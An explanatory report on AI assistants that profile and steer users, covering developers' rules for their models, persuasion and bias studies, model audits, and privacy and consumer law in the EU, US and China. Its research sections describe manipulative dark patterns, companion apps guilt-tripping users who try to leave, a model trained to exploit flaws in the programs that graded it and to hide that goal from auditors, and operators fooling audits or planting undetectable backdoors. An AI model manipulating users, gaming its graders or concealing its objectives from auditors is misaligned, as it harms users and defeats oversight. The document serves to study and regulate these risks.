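OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter standard than it does other companies' products. It promises to be open about the main rules behind ChatGPT's behavior and not to let personalization override the more important ones. But OpenAI can also give ChatGPT instructions that users can't see or override, so users have to trust that those instructions match its promises.

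The 2025 rules also restrict political persuasion. If a user mentions having young daughters and asks to be talked out of voting for a candidate, ChatGPT should give general arguments, not ones tailored to that person. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate and get arguments tailored to them. The rule makes it harder to use ChatGPT to exploit a particular person's fears, but it should hardly reduce persuasion overall, since tailoring added only about half a point to the effect of a political conversation.

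Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts firmer limits on businesses. They can give Claude another name and personality, restrict it to certain tasks and have it withhold information, but they can't turn it against its users, for example through false urgency, threats or lies that could harm them. Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and must be willing to say what it can't help with so that the user can look elsewhere. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic suggests Claude consider whether it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. Claude should also give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people.

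Under either company's rules, a home-care agency could run an assistant that discusses only its own services. That seems fine on the agency's website, where Ines would expect it, but it is much worse if she thinks she is getting neutral advice. A model may not be able to detect whether she thinks so.

### How well models follow the rules

To train a model on written rules, developers typically have it answer many requests that tempt it to break them. Another model grades the answers against the rules, and training makes answers like the highest-graded ones more likely. But OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2026 Model Spec that its models don't yet fully follow the rules in it, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

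*DarkBench* (Kran et al., 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of "dark pattern", such as favoring the developer's own products or encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend. On average, the models showed the pattern being tested in 48% of the tests, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The most common pattern, at 79%, was subtly changing the meaning of a text the user had only asked the model to rephrase. Flattery was the rarest, at 13%. The rates in ordinary use are surely lower, because the prompts invited bad behavior. The models tested are also now old.

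Apps that sell companionship have a stronger reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

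Models usually argue for a political position when told to. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, instructed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to change people's minds about immigration or the minimum wage. In the first of their two experiments, which had 12,988 participants, the models complied in every conversation. On immigration, they raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Claude was the most persuasive. This shows that the models' rules give little protection against an operator who wants its assistant to take sides, though not that the models broke those rules, because arguing for a policy isn't manipulation in itself.

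Political bias is easier to test when a model has no instruction to persuade. In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same subject from opposite political sides. A model counted as even-handed on a pair if it helped equally well with both requests.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
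| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test and had Claude grade the answers, but its own models didn't score highest. Grok scored 96% a few months after it had praised Hitler. The score and the earlier praise are compatible because a test covers a model under one set of instructions, which the operator can change the next day.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That sounds negligible, but most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 200 were political and all the biased replies were among these, the share of political replies with bias could be as high as

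0.0001 / 0.005 = 2%

### What outsiders can check

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May episode, and Anthropic had published Claude's since 2024. Readers can then spot a slanted instruction, but not a slant that comes from training. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, although nothing in its published prompt told it to. xAI explained that the model knew which company had made it and was trying to match the company's views. A dishonest operator could also publish one prompt and use another, or add a line only for certain users. Sealed hardware could prove which prompt is in use, but only if the prompt is part of the software's fingerprint.

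Researchers can look for unequal treatment by asking the same questions from accounts that differ only in their profiles. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2024) added short biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% without a biography. OpenAI found much smaller differences in a 2024 study that varied only users' names. About 0.1% of the differences between ChatGPT's replies reflected a harmful stereotype.

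Matched accounts are good at finding frequent differences. Suppose an assistant recommends a sponsored care agency to 20% of ordinary users and 25% of anxious ones. By the formula for comparing two groups of voters, researchers would need about

2 × 0.225 × 0.775 × (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,100

conversations with each profile. A rare trigger is much harder to find. If only one conversation in 10,000 sets off the steering, 1,000 random tests have a 10% chance of encountering it even once, and researchers would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. An operator could also recognize test accounts and treat them well, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test. Comparing conversations donated by real users would make this kind of cheating harder, but real users differ in many ways besides their profiles.

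Auditors who can see inside a model can do more. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its answers. One such flaw was that the programs supposedly favored recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not.

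Anthropic later had an AI agent audit the same model. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended such audits to 56 models with planted behaviors, including secret loyalties. Some tools uncovered useful evidence on their own but did little to help an AI auditor reach the right conclusion.

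These auditors knew that something might be hidden in a model, and Anthropic wanted the exercises to be informative. But a deceptive company could withhold the training data or give the auditors a clean copy of the model. Testing also has a theoretical limit, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a model's answers can find.

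Some companies now let outside researchers work on their premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The program has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Having researchers on site should make concealment harder, because employees would have to mislead people who work alongside them. But the company still decides whom to admit and what they can see. Checking a model's alignment is also different from checking whether ChatGPT's answers favor its advertisers.

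### Using less of the profile

An assistant can't find a user's weak spot from a profile it doesn't use. Under the new Model Spec, ChatGPT should not use information about someone just because it is available. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and answer questions about its use of personal information fully and accurately. KIberblick describes an example in which a woman has told the assistant she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Under the same rules, ChatGPT should not treat its guess that Ines has Parkinson's disease as something she told it.

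A stricter rule would bar the assistant from using what it remembers about a user on entire subjects. Answers about politics would lose little, since an explanation of a tax proposal shouldn't depend on how the reader votes. The rule also makes sense for credit, because an assistant that remembers someone is desperate for money could steer them to a worse loan. It is harder to apply to health, because safe advice about a medicine may depend on what else the person takes. For health questions, the assistant could ask before using stored information.

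People may lose less than they expect by turning personalization off. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), people judged answers personalized with facts that a model had extracted from real users' chats. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalized answer no better than a generic one. The models marked 20% to 40% more personal facts as relevant than people did. The models also made errors about users, most often by generalizing too far, as when one inferred from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In a small test, a separate checking step raised the share of extracted facts that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

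Turning off a profile doesn't delete it, however, and the assistant can still draw conclusions from the current conversation. If Ines asks about a loan to pay for her father's care, the assistant can infer that she is worried without any memory of earlier chats. Labeling sponsored recommendations doesn't solve this either, since a warning and labels made little difference in the book experiment.

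### Warnings and lessons

Telling people that a message comes from an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). The messages moved opinions on several policies by about 10 points on average, and labeling them made no significant difference, even though most participants believed the labels. That is sensible if the argument is good, since its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it.

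Warning people that an ad targets their personality didn't remove its persuasive advantage in experiments by Carrella and colleagues (2025). But in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) found that people got better at picking out ads aimed at them, by up to 26 percentage points, after they answered a short questionnaire about their own personality and thought about the result. The researchers didn't test whether recognizing an ad made people less likely to buy.

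Short lessons about AI can backfire. Puppart and Aru (2025) taught high school students how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had them solve problems with its help. Students accepted about half of its wrong suggestions. The lesson did not reduce this, but it did make them reject more of the correct ones. The study was small and concerned mistakes rather than deliberate persuasion, but a lesson about persuasion that only makes people more suspicious could also lead them to reject correct advice.

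Finding out whether the assistant was right seems to work better. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answers were much less likely to follow an AI that was always wrong. Ines can't easily get that kind of feedback on a care agency, but she can ask another company's assistant the same question, or ask someone whose parent has used the agency.

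## What does the law say about profiling and manipulation by companies?

European law restricts how companies profile people and bans some kinds of manipulation. American law mostly punishes companies that mislead their customers, and the new state laws on chatbots mainly protect minors. Rules against hidden advertising or specific uses of data are the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to measure how a message changed someone's choices.

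### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU. It requires a company to have a legal ground, such as consent, for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, for example by predicting their health, finances or behavior. It doesn't ban profiling in general, but a company that profiles someone for direct marketing must stop if that person objects.

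Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which include data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and trade union membership. A company usually needs explicit consent to use them. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this category broadly. In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, and treated their partners' names as sensitive because a name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that information can be sensitive even if what it reveals about a person is incorrect. In 2024 it held that orders from an online pharmacy were health data even if the customer might be buying for someone else.

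Under these rulings, Ines's questions about trembling hands are probably health data, even though the patient is her father, and so is the false entry about Parkinson's disease. But a language model can guess something sensitive from almost any long chat log. If every log counts as sensitive, companies will ask everyone for explicit consent, and most people will probably give it without reading what they are agreeing to.

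The GDPR also restricts decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies can make them only if a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. In 2023 the Court ruled that a credit agency makes such a decision itself if lenders rely heavily on its score. A company that sold insurers a health score based on chats could therefore break this rule even if the insurer sent the refusal. An insurer can avoid the rule by having an employee genuinely review each case.

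Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, but enforcement is slow. In 2024, about six years after the original complaint, Ireland's regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million for analyzing users' behavior to target ads without a valid legal basis.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the GDPR are not yet law. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that data which could identify someone would not always count. Companies could then have used many chat logs without names more freely, although a model can still infer a lot from them.

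In its statement *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB, which represents Europe's data protection authorities, strongly urged lawmakers to reject this change. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the current definition. They also want to let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without consent, though people could object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that.

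The Commission also proposed to rewrite the rule on automated decisions so that it no longer gives people a right not to be subject to them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains that the data protection authorities want to keep a ban in principle. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already relaxed its version of the rule. Companies there can now make most automated decisions if they tell people and let them ask for human review, but stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data.

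### The AI Act's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and four of the bans concern manipulation or profiling.

| Ban | What it forbids | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Steering that costs each person little |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Distorting decisions in the same harmful way by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | Weaknesses outside these groups |
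| Social scoring | Scoring people on their behavior or traits, then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion | Scores used fairly in the context the data came from |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that someone will commit a crime only from a profile or personality traits | Predictions that also use facts linked to a crime |

These bans have applied since February 2025 to the companies that supply AI systems and the organizations that use them. For large companies, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under any of the four bans.

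The ban on social scoring may help Ines because it can apply to insurers. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission gave an example of banned scoring in which an insurer sets life insurance premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. The ban might also cover an insurer that used Ines's chats about her family or her job. But the insurer could argue that her questions about Parkinson's disease are directly relevant to its risk.

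The omnibus did change the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, notes that the amendments removed none of the rules already in force and added two bans. The bans cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*. But the amendments delayed the duties for many "high-risk" systems by 16 months, to December 2027. That category includes programs that assess people's creditworthiness or set life and health insurance prices, so people will wait longer for protection against selection.

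### European rules on advertising

The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads through profiles based on sensitive data, and from showing minors any ads based on profiling. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by the groups they belonged to, after the European Commission asked about the practice. The rules cover services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, so they probably don't cover a private conversation with an assistant.

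Since October 2025, another EU regulation has restricted online political ads. Advertisers can target these ads only with data they collected from the person, who must have consented specifically to political advertising, and they can't use profiles based on sensitive data. Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU instead of complying. The regulation is aimed at campaigns and paid messages, so it may not cover an assistant whose own developer has slanted its answers.

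The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices is less well known but may be more useful. It bans some practices outright, including paid search results that don't disclose the payment, so a regulator doesn't have to show that these practices misled anyone or lost them money. It is less clear whether an assistant's recommendation counts as a search result, but hiding that a company paid for it would probably also break the law's general rules against misleading customers.

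### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends heavily on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh that injury.

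In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC charges that it had promised to keep people's health information private, then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. The FTC could bring a similar case if OpenAI showed chats to advertisers after promising not to. A company that openly says it uses chats to choose ads is much harder to accuse of deception. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offense.

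Insurers and lenders that refuse someone because of a report they bought from a consumer reporting agency must also tell the person and name the agency. An AI company that sold profiles for such decisions would probably count as a consumer reporting agency. But the rule generally doesn't cover a company's use of its own records of its dealings with a customer.

Around 20 US states have general privacy laws, most of which let people opt out of targeted advertising. These laws usually define targeted advertising as ads based on what someone did on other companies' websites and apps, so the opt-out often doesn't cover ads that a company chooses using its own users' chats. However, many of the laws require consent to use sensitive data such as a diagnosis.

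States are also passing laws about chatbots. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by mid-March, and *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June. These laws typically require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond safely when users mention self-harm. Their rules against manipulative engagement mostly protect minors, so they do little for an adult whose assistant favors a sponsor.

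Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots goes further by restricting advertising in the chats and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. Oregon's and Washington's companion chatbot laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), and both let individuals sue. Oregon's law also sets damages in advance, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. This helps people who can't show how much money a violation cost them.

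Members of Congress have proposed several federal laws on chat data, but none appears to have passed. The broadest is the People-First Chatbot Act, introduced in July 2026. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the template for the bill, it would limit the use of chat logs for targeted advertising, require adults' consent before companies trained models on their chats, and let people sue. A narrower bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, passed a Senate committee in August after senators removed the right to sue (EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026)). eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) describes another bill, which would extend protections for health and location data to what AI services collect.

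Congress could also weaken the state laws. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but would give AI companies a duty of care. The effect on chatbot laws would depend on the final wording, since a law about advertising in chats doesn't obviously concern how companies develop AI.

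### China

China has the most direct ban on emotional manipulation. Rules in force since July 15, 2026 forbid AI companion services from using it to push people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies also can't foster emotional dependence or make it hard to leave a chat. In most cases, they need explicit consent to share chats with others, and they need separate consent to train models on sensitive information from chats.

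The rules don't cover customer service bots, work assistants or services that answer factual questions, so a general assistant may not be covered unless it offers lasting emotional companionship. Fines are at most about $30,000, but regulators can order a company to stop the service. A different Chinese law bans unreasonable price differences based on automated profiling. That ban would apply to a shop that charged Ines more because she seemed desperate. None of these rules stops the Chinese state from demanding the data.

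### Who controls an inference?

The Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people's data much better than it protects them from conclusions drawn from it. The right to correct errors, for instance, works poorly for predictions. Ines can prove that she doesn't have Parkinson's disease, but not that she will still be working in ten years.

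"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a new right for people about whom companies draw inferences that are intrusive or damaging, hard to verify, and used for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

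One objection is that existing law already does much of this. The GDPR requires companies to process data fairly and accurately, and the Court's rulings on sensitive data and credit scores have strengthened it since 2019. California treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose them on request. Companies also worry about trade secrets and cost. Checking whether an inference is right may also require more personal data, such as Ines's medical records.

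Deciding what counts as reliable is a harder problem. The insurer's profile was wrong about most of the people it flagged, but as a group they made claims far more often than average. A statistician could call the profile reliable for pricing a group, but Ines could still object that it was unreasonable to refuse her because of it. The proposal would at least force the insurer to defend the choice before using the profile.

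### Proving manipulation

The AI Act bans manipulation only when the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and is likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that moves opinions by 13 points with accurate facts would probably not break the ban.

Small effects make it hard to show that steering caused any one person's choice. Suppose a share p₀ of people choose a product without steering and p₁ choose it with steering, and steering puts nobody off. The chance that steering was responsible for a particular buyer's choice is then

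(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The share of choices caused by steering exceeds one half only if steering more than doubles the rate at which people make that choice. In the experiment with free books, the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from an expected 20% to 61.2%, so it caused about 67% of those choices. With the search engine, the share was 22.4%, so the search engine caused only about 11% of those choices. If covert arguments raised support for a policy from 50% to 51%, they would account for about 2% of its supporters.

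A regulator can avoid part of this problem, because the ban also covers harm to groups and harm that is only likely. A company that tests different answers on random groups of users may have measured the effect itself, and a regulator could demand the results. But the regulator would still have to show significant harm. That is especially hard for political persuasion, since changing someone's opinion about a tax doesn't obviously harm them.

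### A sponsored loan

Suppose Ines lives in the EU and has told her assistant over several months about overdue bills and friends she no longer sees. The assistant infers that she is in debt and lonely. When she asks how to pay for her father's care, it recommends borrowing €5,000 for a year at 19% interest from a lender that pays the assistant's company. A credit union would have charged her 9%, so if she repays everything at the end of the year, she pays €500 more in interest.

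The table shows how the main rules would probably apply, including American and Chinese ones if she lived there.

| Rule | If the company hides the payment | If it labels the loan as sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | Breach | Lawful unless the advice is misleading or unfair in another way |
| GDPR | Breach without a valid legal ground for using her chats | Lawful with valid consent, unless the effect on her is significant and the safeguards are missing |
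| AI Act | Possible breach, but hard to prove | Even harder to prove |
| Digital Services Act | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| US rules on deception and unfairness | Breach | Breach only if it causes substantial injury she couldn't avoid |
| Most US state chatbot laws | No specific protection for an adult | No specific protection for an adult |
| China's companion rules | Breach if the service is a companion | Possible breach if the service is a companion |

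Debt isn't sensitive data under the GDPR, and loneliness probably isn't either unless it reveals a health problem such as depression. But in guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that targeted ads don't usually affect people significantly enough to count as automated decisions, but that repeatedly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble might.

The AI Act treats her two weaknesses differently. In its guidelines, the Commission accepted that heavy debt can be an economic situation that companies must not exploit, but said loneliness alone isn't enough because anyone can experience it. The regulator would still need to prove that the assistant distorted people's decisions. If a million indebted users got such advice and it raised the share taking the loan from 2% to 3%, the advice would lead to 10,000 extra loans and €5 million in extra interest.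 But there would be only a one-in-three chance that it had influenced any given borrower, and €500 might not count as significant harm.

A label disclosing the payment removes the clearest breach, but the book experiment suggests it may hardly change what people choose. The law therefore protects Ines much better against a secret payment than against a disclosed one, even if both influence her choice equally.

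### Loyalty, purpose limits and advertising bans

One proposed remedy is a duty of loyalty. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding intimate data should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty that would bar companies from using people's data against their interests. Under such a duty, the assistant couldn't recommend the 19% loan over the 9% one in return for money, even if it labeled the payment. Ines would have to prove the conflict of interest, but not that it had changed her decision.

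Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users. They argued that for a company that earns its money from targeted ads, a weak duty to users would change little and a strong one would be incompatible with its business. Their argument is a good reason to be skeptical of a vague duty, but a law could specify which conflicts of interest it forbids. Courts would also have to decide how to reconcile loyalty to a user with reporting a credible threat.

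Purpose limits are more precise. As introduced, the Youth AI Privacy Act would have let companies use minors' messages only to answer them or to address safety problems, according to the Office of Senator Markey. The same rule for adults would forbid the company to sell Ines's profile to an insurer or use her old chats to choose ads. A regulator could check compliance by tracing where the data went. Companies would have less training data and earn less from advertising. OpenAI still earns so little per user from ads that it could probably afford the loss, but the loss will be harder to afford if its ads become as profitable as Meta's.

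Some of the state bills would ban companies from selling chat logs or using what people write for advertising, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). A weaker version would ban ads based on stored profiles but allow ads that fit the current conversation. The EDPB favors encouraging such contextual ads over ads based on past behavior. Contextual ads work well on a cooking website, but a conversation can itself be intimate. If Ines is writing about unpaid bills, a contextual ad could offer her an expensive loan.

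In the United States, a broad ban would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing. Winters and colleagues (2026), in *People-First Chatbot Bill*, say they drafted their model law with such challenges in mind, but no court has tested it.

A ban on payments for recommendations inside answers seems to fit the loan case best. Companies could still sell labeled ads in a separate box, and a regulator could look for contracts and payments instead of trying to detect a slight bias in millions of chats. The ban wouldn't stop a company from recommending a loan from its own bank, because no outside lender would be paying for the recommendation. Preventing that would require a duty of loyalty or a specific ban on favoring the company's own products.
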